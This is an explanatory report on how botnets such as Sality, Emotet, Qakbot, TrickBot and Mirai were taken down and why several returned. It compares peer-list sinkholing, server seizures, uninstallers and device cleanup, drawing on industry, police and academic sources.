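Sality began in 2003 as a virus that attached itself to program files and spread when people copied those files over shared folders, USB sticks and file-sharing services. The peer-to-peer version appeared in early 2008, and its only function was to download and run other malware. For the last eight years this was mostly EggJagger, a program that watches the clipboard for cryptocurrency addresses and replaces them with the operator's, so that victims' payments go to the operator. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) estimates that this brought in at least 12.1 million rubles, or about $150,000. The operator also used the botnet to attack websites. One day after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began in 2022, the targets included a Ukrainian forum where people were discussing the offensive against Kharkiv.

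Sality included over a million machines at its peak and spanned more than 11 million internet addresses over two decades, according to Europol figures reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *International Operation Disrupts Sality P2P Botnet*. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, reported the second figure as 11 million infected devices. That is probably far too high, since the Torpig study found that one machine can go through hundreds of addresses.

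By August 2026, just over 15,000 infected machines were left, according to CrowdStrike. If both figures are roughly right, Sality had lost about 98 percent of its machines while the operator was still in full control. Nobody seems to have measured why, but a likely reason is that people replaced old computers. The takedown therefore dealt with the remains of a botnet that had mostly died out. CrowdStrike didn't explain how it counted, which matters because Rossow and colleagues found that the common method of asking each reachable bot for its peer list can miss 99 percent of a botnet.

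### The action of 31 August 2026

Each Sality bot checks every 40 minutes whether the super peers on its list are still online. The bot raises a peer's reputation if it answers and lowers it if it doesn't, and eventually deletes peers that fail to answer. CrowdStrike used this routine against the botnet.

Joining the botnet was simple once CrowdStrike's researchers understood the protocol. The bots accepted any computer they could reach that gave the right replies, without testing whether it was infected. CrowdStrike then interfered with the checks so that bots removed real super peers from their lists, and it replaced them with the addresses of its own sinkholes. It has not published the exact messages it used.

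The attempt to cut off the botnet targeted the super peers first because they formed the backbone of the network. The operator sent instructions as URL packs, which listed web addresses for downloading malware, and file packs, which contained the malware itself. Neither could keep spreading once the super peers were disconnected from one another.

Most of the infected machines were behind firewalls or routers, so CrowdStrike could not contact them and had to wait for them to connect. When one of them reached a sinkhole during a routine check, the sinkhole wiped the machine's peer list. These bots presumably learned the sinkholes' addresses from super peers that CrowdStrike had already dealt with. A computer that is on all day makes 36 checks, so machines in constant use would have reached a sinkhole quickly, but one that was switched off would not do so until somebody started it again.

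Bots that already had a URL pack could still have fetched malware from the addresses in it without help from other bots. The last packs for Sality's two networks contained only nine addresses in total, some probably on hacked websites. US agencies seized Sality-linked domains at the same time, and police in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against others hosted in Europe.

### Who vouches for the result?

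Most public information about the operation comes from CrowdStrike, which sells security products and advertises them below its announcement. Only CrowdStrike claims that the operation isolates every bot, and Kapko reports that the company considers the botnet irrecoverable.

The official statements make more limited claims. The US Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* confirms that CrowdStrike and the agencies carried out a peer-to-peer sinkhole operation and that the authorities seized domains. It also says that the non-profit Shadowserver Foundation is working with internet providers to find infected machines and notify their owners. But it gives no number of machines, announces no arrests and does not claim that the effect is permanent. The figures for the botnet's peak size and the length of the investigation come from a statement by Europol,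 which had supported the investigation since 2017.

The operator is still free. CrowdStrike believes the group works from Bashkortostan, a region of Russia, but The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* notes that officials have not named anyone and that the operator may try to rebuild. 24 Chasa's *България участва в разбиването на глобална хакерска мрежа, действала над 20 години*, a Bulgarian news report, reports that experts are still watching the network for such an attempt.

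No report since then appears to describe the operator regaining control, but this is only weak evidence that the botnet is gone for good. Retadup had looked finished for much longer before its servers came back, as The Hacker News' *Retadup Worm Resurfaces 7 Years After Takedown to Spread CoffeeLoader Malware* (2026) also reports.

If Sality's bots accept any computer that uses their protocol, the operator could in principle rejoin the network the same way CrowdStrike joined it. He could contact super peers whose addresses he still has and offer himself as a peer, and unlike CrowdStrike, he has the key for signing malware. CrowdStrike has presumably planned for this, and he couldn't reach bots behind firewalls unless they contacted him first. Still, somebody may have to keep the sinkholes running and watch the super peers for as long as any remain.

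### The malware keeps copying itself

CrowdStrike's operation cut the operator off from the infected machines, but it did not disinfect them. Sality can spread without the operator. It attaches itself to program files, and opening an infected file on another computer may start a new infection there. CrowdStrike names this as one of the two reasons the botnet lasted so long, and nothing in its account suggests that the copying has stopped. The versions of Conficker that could copy themselves kept growing for almost two years after defenders began blocking their domains. Sality is unlikely to grow like that, given how far it had shrunk, but new infections will probably slow its decline.

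CrowdStrike acknowledges that the programs Sality installed earlier are also still running. EggJagger may therefore still be sending victims' payments to the operator, even though he can no longer send commands to their machines.

Cleanup now depends on the machines' owners. All infected machines contact CrowdStrike's sinkholes, so they are easy to identify, and Shadowserver can pass their addresses to internet providers. Machines infected with Conficker could be identified and reported in the same way, but notification had no measurable effect on how fast that botnet declined. Owners of Sality machines have more reason to act than Conficker's did, because the malware can still steal from them. The Next Web's *CrowdStrike and the FBI are dismantling Sality after 23 years* (2026) points out that the disconnected computers still have whatever weakness let Sality in.

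### Kelihos came back until police arrested its operator

Defenders had used peer-list manipulation before, with mixed results. The best comparison is Kelihos, a botnet that mainly sent spam and appeared in late 2010, shortly after the takedown of Waledac. Researchers poisoned the peer lists of its first version in September 2011 and those of its second in March 2012. Both operations succeeded in redirecting the bots to sinkholes. But a very similar botnet replaced the second version in less than a day, according to Dark Reading's *Botnet Takedowns Spur Debate Over Effectiveness, Ethics* (2013). Security companies disagreed on whether the old botnet had survived.

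The difference matters to the owners of the sinkholed machines, because the operator may never have regained control of them, but it hardly matters to everyone who received the spam. Brian Foster of the security company Damballa complained at the time that takedowns were haphazard, missed backup channels and failed to lead to arrests. Microsoft's Richard Boscovich replied that they had led to many cleaned computers and better cooperation, though he conceded that it was not yet clear whether there were fewer botnets.

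In 2017, police arrested Pyotr Levashov, the main person behind Kelihos and, before it, Waledac and Storm. By then the botnet was in its fifth generation. CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet* describes how the company spread a forged peer list so that the bots could contact only a sinkhole run by law enforcement. Soon 50,541 infected machines had connected to the sinkhole, out of an estimated 50,000 to 75,000. Kelihos does not seem to have returned.

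Much the same technique gained defenders less than a day in 2012 but apparently ended the botnet in 2017. Levashov's arrest is the obvious explanation, since he had rebuilt his business after every earlier takedown. A single case can't prove this, and the 2017 operation may also have been better prepared. Sality's operator is at large, which is a bad sign, but he might not find it worth starting again because the botnet had become small and its known profits were modest.

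### GameOver Zeus and Glassworm

GameOver Zeus, the peer-to-peer version of Zeus, appeared in September 2011 and seemed designed to withstand the attacks that had repeatedly hit older Zeus botnets. Despite its blacklist, defenders took it down in 2014 by manipulating its peer lists, the same kind of technique that CrowdStrike later adapted for Sality. A new variant followed, so somebody still had the code and was willing to use it. Many of the old infections also remained, and Asghari and his co-authors were still finding them in their logs in late 2014.

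Glassworm, a botnet that CrowdStrike disrupted on 26 May 2026, was built differently. It infected the computers of software developers through booby-trapped extensions and code packages, then used their stolen passwords to plant malicious code in more than 300 projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Its bots didn't form a peer-to-peer network of their own. They looked up the location of the command servers in public services that nobody can easily shut down, as CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026) describes:

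| Channel | How the bots used it |
|---|---|
| Solana, a cryptocurrency blockchain | Read server addresses from notes attached to transactions |
| BitTorrent's peer-to-peer directory | Looked up settings stored under keys built into the malware |
| Google Calendar | Read parts of server addresses from the titles of events |
| Rented servers | Connected directly to download malware |

CrowdStrike, Google and Shadowserver cut all four channels at 14:00 UTC. If they had missed one, the operators could have used it to send the bots new addresses for the other three. If defenders had an independent 90 percent chance of cutting each channel, they would cut all four only about 66 percent of the time (0.9^4). In the remaining cases, the operators might recover every channel they had lost.

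Infected machines now contact an address that CrowdStrike controls. The company didn't explain in its announcement how it dealt with the blockchain, whose records nobody can delete. There appears to be no report yet of Glassworm's return. But its operators adopted new programming languages and ways of spreading for over a year before the takedown, and they may still have passwords they stole from developers.

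### Would a better protocol have held out?

CrowdStrike attributes Sality's defeat to its design, which is partly right. A botnet's operator can normally send the bots new code when somebody finds a flaw. Sality's operator couldn't easily do so, because a new version would have had to compete with the old one for the same program files. Version 4 fixed a serious flaw in how version 3 downloaded files, but the old bots did not switch to it, and the two networks ran side by side until 2026. Any weakness in how the bots chose their peers was therefore permanent. Levashov, by contrast, released a more robust version of Kelihos after each takedown.

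The lack of authentication is less clearly a mistake. An operator could give each bot a proof of membership, but a defender could deliberately infect a computer, extract the proof and use it to join the botnet. The proof would not reveal whether a defender controlled the machine. If the operator instead approved every peer personally, the bots would depend on him for new lists of approved peers, and defenders could attack the channel he used to send them. Rossow and colleagues therefore treat reliance on untrusted peers as a weakness of peer-to-peer botnets in general.

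Better protocols can still make a botnet much harder to attack. In *An Advanced Hybrid Peer-to-Peer Botnet*, Wang, Sparks and Zou proposed a design with individual encryption for each bot, and claimed that it would be harder to shut down, monitor and hijack than the botnets of the time. But the design was only on paper, and Sality's reputation scheme and the Zeus blacklist had also looked strong until defenders found a way around them. Independent backup channels are probably a more serious obstacle than any improvement to the peer lists, because they let a botnet recover after its peer network has fallen. Glassworm had such channels, and defenders succeeded only by cutting all of them at once.

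A botnet can last for years even if its protocol is weak. ZeroAccess was one of the longest-lived peer-to-peer botnets in 2012, yet Rossow and colleagues judged it relatively easy to sinkhole in their study. Some botnets probably survive because nobody has done the work needed to take them down. Sality's protocol was already open to inspection at the time of that study, and the botnet ran for more than thirteen years longer. Tillmann Werner, a CrowdStrike researcher who co-wrote the study, called the Sality operation the company's most complex botnet takeover.

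## How did Emotet and Qakbot return after police seized their servers?

Police seized Emotet's servers in January 2021 and Qakbot's in August 2023, but the people who wrote the malware stayed free. Emotet was inactive for almost ten months, then returned through computers infected with TrickBot, a botnet that had itself survived a takedown. Qakbot reappeared in small amounts after three and a half months. US prosecutors say its leader had meanwhile found ways to keep attacking companies without a botnet.

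### How the loader business worked

Emotet began in 2014 as malware that stole banking data. Around 2017, its operators turned to distributing other people's malware, according to *Keeping Up with the Emotets* (Boyarchuk, Mariani and colleagues, 2023). Like Bredolab's operators, they infected computers and sold access to other groups, but their customers were more dangerous. These groups stole data or installed ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them.

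Emotet spread by spam. It stole e-mails from infected computers and sent malicious replies to real conversations, so they seemed to come from somebody the recipient knew. The attached Word or Excel file contained a macro, a small program inside a document, which infected the computer if the recipient allowed it to run. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, saw newly infected test machines begin sending spam after 35 to 45 minutes. Each bot could send a dozen or more messages a minute, or about 17,000 a day if it never stopped. The operators could therefore rebuild a large botnet from a few hundred machines.

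The operators of TrickBot and Qakbot were customers of Emotet, and both programs could also install other malware themselves. TrickBot could steal passwords and spread through a company's network, which made an infected office computer much more valuable to a ransomware group. In 2020, a typical attack installed Emotet, then TrickBot, then the Ryuk ransomware. Cryptolaemus, a group of researchers who tracked Emotet, told The Record that TrickBot had also installed Emotet in the past, a practice they called "Operation Party Line" (*Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*, 2021).

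This trade also gave Emotet a backup, whether or not the groups intended it. A computer infected with both Emotet and TrickBot had two separate command channels. If police cut the Emotet channel, whoever controlled TrickBot could still install a new copy of Emotet.

Servers were a small expense for the Emotet group. The UK's National Crime Agency, quoted in Vumetric's *European Authorities Disrupt Emotet* (2021), found that the group moved $10.5 million through one cryptocurrency platform over two years and spent almost $500,000 on its infrastructure in the same period. The $10.5 million was not necessarily all profit, but the group could evidently afford new servers.

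Qakbot's administrators took a share of what ransomware victims paid. The Justice Department, quoted by SC Media, said they received fees "corresponding to approximately $58 million in ransoms" between October 2021 and April 2023. Sophos, a security company, says the group itself received the $58 million, which is probably a misreading, since the fees would have been only part of the ransoms.

### TrickBot survived the loss of 94 percent of its core servers

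TrickBot appeared in 2016 as the successor to Dyre, banking malware whose operators Russian authorities had arrested. The two programs shared much of their code, so someone with access to Dyre's code had apparently avoided arrest.

In October 2020, Microsoft, ESET, Symantec and several telecommunications companies took down 94 percent of TrickBot's core servers because they feared that criminals might use the botnet to interfere with the US presidential election. Dark Reading's *In the Fight Against Cybercrime, Takedowns Are Only Temporary* reports that the operators started reviving the network within a few weeks.

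The remaining 6 percent of the servers probably mattered because a bot needs only one working contact, which is also why a peer-to-peer botnet can survive the loss of most of its machines. If each bot knew 20 servers and the losses were independent, about 71 percent of the bots (1 − 0.94^20) would still know a working server, through which the operators could send them new addresses.

Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security company Check Point counted over 140,000 TrickBot victims, both organisations and individuals, in 149 countries after 1 November 2020. This is the figure usually cited for TrickBot's activity after the takedown. Check Point also ranked TrickBot as the most prevalent malware in May, June and September 2021. These figures, which come from the company's own monitoring, are good evidence that TrickBot survived. They don't show how much smaller it had become, because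 the researchers give no comparable count from before the takedown.

TrickBot's operators didn't even have to hide their servers well. Eight addresses appeared in as many as 61 campaigns, and all of them had been used for at least five months. Ladutska and colleagues concluded that taking a botnet down is easier than keeping it down.

### How police took over Emotet

Authorities in eight countries, including Germany, the Netherlands, Ukraine and the United States, took part in the Emotet operation. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021), a joint statement with Europol dated 27 January, describes several hundred servers worldwide. Some managed infected computers, while others spread the malware or served paying customers. Police gained control of the servers from the inside and redirected the infected computers to servers run by police.

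Police then used Emotet's update system against it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, which summarises an FBI affidavit, foreign police replaced the malware on the seized servers with their own file. Bots downloaded this file during their next scheduled update, and it stopped the operators from communicating with them. The file did not affect other malware that customers had already installed through Emotet.

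The affidavit gives a figure of about 1.6 million computers between 1 April 2020 and 17 January 2021, based on their internet addresses. As with Torpig, counting addresses probably overstates the number of machines. For comparison, *Emotet Redux* (2022), by the network company Lumen's research team, Black Lotus Labs, gives an average of 40,000 bots a day in 2019.

The police file also contained a timed uninstaller that ran at 1 p.m. on 25 April 2021 by each computer's clock, according to SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*. A Europol spokesperson confirmed to the site that Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office had led this step. Roughly one million computers had received the file, according to SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation*.

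The uninstaller removed the settings that started Emotet automatically and deleted its services. WaterISAC's *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021) notes that the uninstaller left some files behind and didn't remove malware from other groups. There was also some doubt about whether it ran on computers in the United States. Still, the cleanup was much more thorough than any for Conficker or Bredolab.

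Boyarchuk and colleagues write that Ukrainian police caught two men who managed Emotet's servers, whereas OCCRP's *Europol* (2021) cites a police statement that two Ukrainian participants had been identified. Neither report mentions the capture of whoever wrote the malware.

### The return on 14 November 2021

On Sunday 14 November 2021, security researcher Luca Ebach noticed that a TrickBot infection had downloaded a new version of Emotet. Cisco's research team, Talos, saw several TrickBot servers sending commands to many different groups of bots to download it too. According to Unit 42, Emotet was sending large amounts of spam again by the next day. Cryptolaemus told The Record that the new botnet didn't seem very large yet, and that its members had known Emotet could come back this way.

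Some of these TrickBot infections may have come from the old Emotet. If Emotet had installed TrickBot on a computer in 2020, the police uninstaller would have removed Emotet but left TrickBot, which could then have installed the new Emotet. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happened.

The operators had also kept some of their stolen data, so they could send convincing spam without first stealing more e-mails. Talos found that many of the new spam messages were replies to conversations dating back to October 2020, before the seizure.

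Customer demand may have helped Emotet return. Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* cites analysts at the security firm AdvIntel, who believed that the group behind Conti, another ransomware program, had pushed for the return because it relied on Emotet to get into victims' networks. Boyarchuk and colleagues call this a widespread belief, but neither source gives conclusive evidence.

The operators did have to replace most of the technical infrastructure:

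| Part of the botnet | Before the seizure | After the return |
|---|---|---|
| Separate botnets | Three (epochs 1 to 3) | Two new ones (epochs 4 and 5) |
| Encryption | RSA, with one key for encrypting and validating traffic | Elliptic curve cryptography, with separate keys for the two tasks |
| Relays on infected computers | As many as 80 percent of command servers in 2019 | None seen by March 2022 |
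| Check on new bots | List of running programs, sent at first contact | Separate modules that collect more detail about the computer |

The operators probably had to change their keys, because police had controlled the old servers and may have copied the private keys stored there. The last change in the table gave the operators extra details that helped them tell real victims from computers that analysts had set up to spy on the botnet, according to WeLiveSecurity (2023), the research site of the security company ESET.

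Emotet was soon useful to other criminals again. By 7 December, just over three weeks after the first new infection, Cryptolaemus had confirmed that Emotet was installing Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for testing network security that intruders also use to control computers inside a company.

### How large was the new Emotet?

Black Lotus Labs counted approximately 130,000 different bots between November 2021 and early March 2022, about 8 percent of the Justice Department's 1.6 million. Because the two periods differ in length, monthly averages give a fairer comparison. The counts averaged roughly 170,000 bots a month before the seizure and 36,000 afterwards, or about a fifth as many. This comparison is still rough, because the two counts used different methods and hardly any bots joined before mid-January.

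Ladutska and colleagues at Check Point gave a much higher estimate, reporting that Emotet's activity since November was at least half of what they had seen in January 2021. They didn't say how they measured activity. It could have grown faster than the number of bots if each bot sent more spam. Talos described the first campaigns as much smaller than those at Emotet's peak.

The number of bots also fluctuated, falling to 2,855 after 4 March 2022 and recovering to 6,435 by the time Black Lotus Labs published its findings. Later that spring, Bitsight's *Emotet Botnet Rises Again* reported that since March the botnet had sent spam to over three million addresses and stolen more than 300,000 sets of e-mail credentials. Emotet was therefore a serious threat again, though probably smaller than before.

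### Microsoft's change to Office did what the seizure had not

In July 2022, Microsoft began blocking macros by default in Office documents from the internet. Emotet had depended on these macros, and ESET recorded a significant drop in infections and no significant activity that summer. The operators tried other file types, but none worked as well.

ESET saw three campaigns in March 2023. The first, around 8 March, still used Word macros, which most recipients could no longer run. Between 13 and 18 March the operators switched to files for OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, with a malicious script hidden behind a "View" button. From 20 March they sent fake US tax forms. Both botnets were inactive by the beginning of April and still inactive when ESET published its account in July 2023.

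Three months of silence proved little on its own, because Emotet had taken longer breaks before. ESET also mentions a rumour that the operators had sold one or both botnets in January 2023. It couldn't confirm this, but found a new debugging feature that seemed intended for someone who didn't fully understand the malware.

The timing still makes Microsoft's change look important. The police seizure removed Emotet's command channel and most of its bots, so it needed new servers and a partner willing to install it. After Microsoft's change, Emotet had servers and bots but could no longer infect new computers efficiently, because the new default reduced the supply of vulnerable machines. The change also protected people from other malware that used macros, including Qakbot.

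### Qakbot lost its bots but kept its customers and spam

Rustam Gallyamov, a Russian living in Moscow, allegedly developed Qakbot and controlled it from 2008. Like Emotet, it spread mostly through spam and gave ransomware groups access to infected computers.

The FBI gained access to the Qakbot botnet on 25 August 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Resources for Victims of the Qakbot Malware*. Researchers at Secureworks, who were monitoring Qakbot independently, noticed the disruption the same day. The department's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* describes how the FBI redirected the bots to its own servers and instructed them to download an uninstaller. As with Emotet, the uninstaller removed only the botnet's own malware. The authorities also seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency.

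The FBI identified over 700,000 infected computers, more than 200,000 of them in the United States. According to Shadowserver's *News & Insights*, the 700,000 figure comes from the criminals' own database of infections between July 2019 and August 2023. Many owners must have cleaned or discarded their computers during those four years, so SC Media can't be right that the operation removed Qakbot from all 700,000. The number of computers that ran the uninstaller would be a better measure of the cleanup, but the department's announcement doesn't include it.

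Police arrested nobody in the Qakbot takedown, and part of the operation kept running. In October 2023, Cisco Talos described a phishing campaign that had begun in early August and continued through the takedown. It distributed the Ransom Knight ransomware and Remcos, which gives an intruder remote access to a computer. Talos attributed the campaign, with moderate confidence, to people connected with Qakbot because its Windows shortcut files contained the serial number of a disk drive used in earlier Qakbot campaigns. Talos inferred that the FBI had taken the command servers but left the group's system for sending spam intact.

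Qakbot itself returned on 11 December 2023, about three and a half months after the takedown. Microsoft found a phishing campaign aimed at hotels and other hospitality businesses, in which the sender posed as a US tax agency employee. Help Net Security's *Qakbot returns in fresh assault on hospitality sector* called it the first Qakbot campaign since the takedown, and both that report and SC Media's *New QakBot phishing campaign appears, months after FBI takedown* described it as small. There seems to be no public count of the machines it infected.

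The US charges against Gallyamov suggest that he no longer needed the botnet. An indictment unsealed on 22 May 2025 alleges that he and his associates turned to "spam bomb" attacks, tricking a company's employees into granting them access to its computers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National and Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted*, they continued these attacks until at least January 2025 and also deployed the ransomware programs Black Basta and Cactus. No court has tested these allegations. Gallyamov was believed to be in Russia and was not in custody.

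The department also filed a claim to keep more than $24 million in cryptocurrency seized from him. That is almost three times the value seized in 2023, but much of the increase must have come from a higher bitcoin price, because the 2023 seizure included over 170 bitcoin and a second one in April 2025 added just over 30, plus about $700,000 in other tokens.

### Did the takedowns fail?

Police seized the servers of DanaBot, another loader and password stealer, in May 2025 during Operation Endgame, a continuing international campaign against several malware services, and US prosecutors charged 16 people. In November 2025, the security company Zscaler reported a new version with new command servers. The operators had again needed about six months to return, even though police had also acted against other loaders.

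| Botnet and takedown | What defenders removed | What survived | Time until return | Size after return compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrickBot, October 2020 | 94% of core servers | Some servers, bots, operators, code | A few weeks | Unknown; over 140,000 later victims |
| Emotet, January 2021 | Servers and most existing bots | Developers, code, stolen e-mails, TrickBot's bots | 9.6 months | Probably between a tenth and a half |
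| Qakbot, August 2023 | Servers, reachable bots, $8.6 million | Developers, code, spam system, customers | 3.5 months | Unknown; first campaign was small |
| DanaBot, May 2025 | Servers | Code and people able to use it | About 6 months | Unknown |

All four botnets in the table came back, so the takedowns failed if the aim was eradication. But the table can't show what share of takedowns fail, since these cases are well known partly because the botnets returned. Necurs, a large botnet that distributed other malware, mostly disappeared after Microsoft and Bitsight led a takedown in March 2020, though it had recovered from earlier periods of inactivity.

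A takedown can also be worthwhile when it only buys time. Emotet was silent for 9.6 months after the seizure, but its operators had also stopped sending spam for more than five months in 2020 without any police action. They were active for only a little over half of the year before the seizure. If they would otherwise have kept to that pattern, police prevented perhaps five or six months of spam. The benefit was somewhat larger than this, because an Emotet infection could still give customers access to the infected computer during a break from spamming.

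There is fairly good evidence that the takedown weakened Emotet, which by most measurements was well below its former size in early 2022. The evidence for Qakbot is suggestive, since the only campaign with a reported size was small and Qakbot's alleged leader apparently changed methods. There is little evidence either way for TrickBot. A smaller botnet may also be harder to attack again, as Emotet's operators used the interruption to improve its encryption and make it harder for researchers to monitor.

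David Monnier of the security company Team Cymru told Dark Reading that temporary takedowns are worth it if they take more time and effort from criminals than from defenders. Server seizures alone may not meet this standard, because the Emotet group spent so little on servers. Removing the bots makes more work for criminals, who have to infect those machines again. Emotet's operators avoided part of that work by borrowing TrickBot's bots, which they could do only because TrickBot still worked after the action against it thirteen months earlier.

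## Why does Mirai persist although its authors were caught?

Mirai is a worm that turns cameras, routers and other household devices into bots. Its authors pleaded guilty in a US court, unlike the developers of Emotet and Qakbot, who stayed free and could rebuild. Botnets built from Mirai's code are still active ten years after it first appeared because one author had published the code before anyone knew who he was and because many household devices are still easy to break into.

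### Factory passwords

Mirai got into devices that still had their factory-set username and password. It used Telnet, an old system for controlling a computer remotely by typing commands. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reports that each bot contacted random internet addresses and, if a device answered, tried ten logins picked at random from a list of 62. If a device's login appeared once on the list, a single visit would succeed about 16 percent of the time (10/62). With thousands of bots scanning, another bot would soon try the same device.

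The bot sent the new device's address and working login to a server run by the operator. A separate program then logged in, checked the device's processor type and installed a matching version of Mirai. The original Mirai therefore could not spread once its operator's servers were gone, unlike Conficker, which could copy itself from one computer to the next without any help.

Once installed, Mirai deleted its own file and ran only in memory. It also shut down the programs that allowed remote logins, along with any rival malware it found. Restarting the device therefore removed Mirai but also reopened the remote login with the same factory password. Owners of many cheap cameras and video recorders could do little about this, because those devices had no way to update their built-in software. *Hey, you, keep away from my device* (2017) says this of the infected devices in general, but at least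 one internet provider patched its customers' routers.

### How fast Mirai grew

Antonakakis and his co-authors watched Mirai for seven months through a network telescope of 4.7 million addresses. They could recognise its probes by the sequence number that starts every internet connection. This number is normally random, but Mirai's code set it equal to the address it was contacting. The team recorded 116.2 billion packets with this match, while chance would have produced about 86 in the dataset.

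These packets came from 55.4 million addresses, about 90 times the number of bots at Mirai's peak. The team counted only the addresses that were scanning at the start of each hour, to avoid counting the same device again whenever its address changed.

| Time | Estimated number of bots |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2016, after 10 minutes | 11,000 |
| After 20 hours | 64,500 |
| September 2016 | 200,000 to 300,000 |
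| End of November 2016 | 600,000 |
| End of February 2017 | About 100,000 |

The paper gives an initial doubling time of 75 minutes, longer than for some earlier worms (Blaster, from 2003, doubled every nine minutes). The 75-minute figure appears to be an average over the first 20 hours, since that rate allows 16 doublings in 20 hours, enough to turn one device into 65,536. It describes the actual growth poorly, because Mirai reached 11,000 devices almost at once, probably because a scan earlier that night had already found them, and then took almost eight hours on average to double.

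The number of bots peaked in November because one version of Mirai began to exploit a flaw in a system that internet providers use to manage their customers' routers. Many of the newly infected routers were in Europe, and the number of bots dropped again after providers there patched them. The later fall to 100,000 was concentrated in a few networks. Telefónica Colombia alone lost 38,589 bots, or 98.5 percent of its total, which suggests that the company itself took some action.

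### The attacks of 2016 and the published code

Mirai's operators used it to flood websites and networks with traffic. Bursztein's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* reports that a September 2016 attack on the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs reached 623 gigabits per second, by far the largest of the 269 attacks on the site since July 2012. Akamai, which had been protecting the site, had to withdraw its support.

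The French hosting company OVH reported an even larger attack, from 145,000 devices. On 21 October, an attack on Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, cut many users off from Amazon, Netflix, Twitter and many other sites. Bursztein, a co-author of the measurement study, thinks the real targets were gaming platforms, because the same botnet attacked little else.

On 30 September, between the OVH and Dyn attacks, someone calling himself Anna-senpai published Mirai's source code on a hacking forum and announced his retirement. In January 2017, Krebs identified him as Paras Jha, a student at Rutgers University. Jha, Josiah White and a third person later pleaded guilty to charges, some of them related to Mirai.

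By then the code had been public for months. Antonakakis and his co-authors collected 1,028 samples of Mirai and traced the servers the samples contacted. They found 33 groups of servers that shared no infrastructure with each other. Some groups may have had the same operator, since their targets overlapped. But newer botnets had already overtaken the original by mid-October, about two weeks after the code was released.

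At least one of the new operators had no connection to Mirai's authors. Daniel Kaye, a British man, ran the version that exploited the router flaw. The code was badly written, and on 26 November it knocked 900,000 Deutsche Telekom routers offline while trying to infect them. Kaye also admitted that a Liberian internet provider had paid him $10,000 to attack its competitor Lonestar Cell, which suffered 616 attacks. Police arrested him in February 2017, and a German court gave him a suspended sentence.

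No arrest could end Mirai once its code was public, whereas arresting Emotet's developers might have ended Emotet, because few other people had its code. *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things* attributes the spread of new Mirai variants largely to the code's publication. The variants' operators competed for the same devices, and the successful ones found a new flaw, concentrated on one region or closed an entry point that rivals had left open. *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware?* tracked infections until May 2020 and still counted Mirai's variants among the dominant malware families for IoT devices.

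### A simple model of reinfection

A short calculation shows why restarting devices isn't enough. Suppose that every vulnerable device is either clean or infected, and that a cleaned device can catch the malware again immediately. When almost all devices are clean, each bot infects b others a day. Infected devices are cleaned at a rate of c a day, so an infection lasts 1/c days on average. If i is the infected share of vulnerable devices, it changes at the rate

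di/dt = b · i · (1 − i) − c · i

The first term shrinks as i grows because bots find fewer clean devices. The infected share stops changing when new infections balance cleaning, which happens at

i = 1 − c/b

With b = 2 and c = 0.5, the share of infected devices settles at 75 percent. Doubling the cleaning rate to 1 reduces it to 50 percent. The malware dies out only if owners clean their devices at least as fast as bots can infect new ones.

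Patching works differently because it reduces the number of devices that can be infected. *IoT Security* (2018) models Mirai's spread using the number of vulnerable devices N, the number of internet addresses Ω, the rate μ at which a bot scans addresses, and the probability q that it guesses the login. b is roughly qμN/Ω, so halving the number of vulnerable devices halves b. If a share p of vulnerable devices is patched or replaced, the malware can't sustain itself once b(1 − p) falls below c. At the original cleaning rate, this requires p to exceed 75 percent.

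| Measure (b = 2 at the start) | Infected share of all originally vulnerable devices |
|---|---|
| Cleaning rate of 0.5 a day | 75% |
| Cleaning rate of 1 a day | 50% |
| Cleaning rate of 0.5, half of the devices patched | 25% |
| Cleaning rate of 0.5, more than 75% patched | 0% |

A single cleanup achieves very little in this model. If every owner restarted their devices on the same day and 99 percent of the infections disappeared, the botnet would return to half its former size in about three days.

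Seizing the servers of an original-style Mirai botnet has a much larger effect, because the bots then can't infect anything and b drops to zero. At a cleaning rate of 0.5 a day, the number of bots would halve every 33 hours, whereas Conficker took about 77 weeks to halve. A single Mirai botnet is therefore fairly easy to destroy, but other operators have their own servers and can infect the same devices after a restart.

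The model treats all devices as equally easy to infect and clean, although a security camera may run for months without a restart. It includes one botnet instead of many competing ones, and a fixed number of devices, although people keep buying new ones. It also leaves out anything people do to protect a device when they clean it.

### What happened to real customers

Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, tested parts of this with a European internet provider. They infected seven devices in a laboratory, restarted them and reconnected them to the internet. None was still running Mirai after the restart, but six were reinfected, after average times ranging from under two minutes to 47 minutes. The seventh was not reinfected because it refused further logins for half an hour after a wrong password.

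The average for the six was about 21 minutes, or roughly 69 infections a day if somebody restarted the device after each one. If this were typical, b would be far above 2. About 99 percent of vulnerable devices would be infected at any moment, and doubling the cleaning rate would hardly change that share.

The provider's customers did much better than the laboratory devices. The researchers randomly assigned customers with infections to one of three groups:

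| Treatment | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median infection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| E-mail | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Quarantine with instructions | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |

Quarantined customers could reach only a few dozen websites until they reported fixing the problem or the provider released them. Quarantine clearly helped, though the groups were small. E-mailing customers made no measurable difference, which fits the poor results of notifying owners about Conficker.

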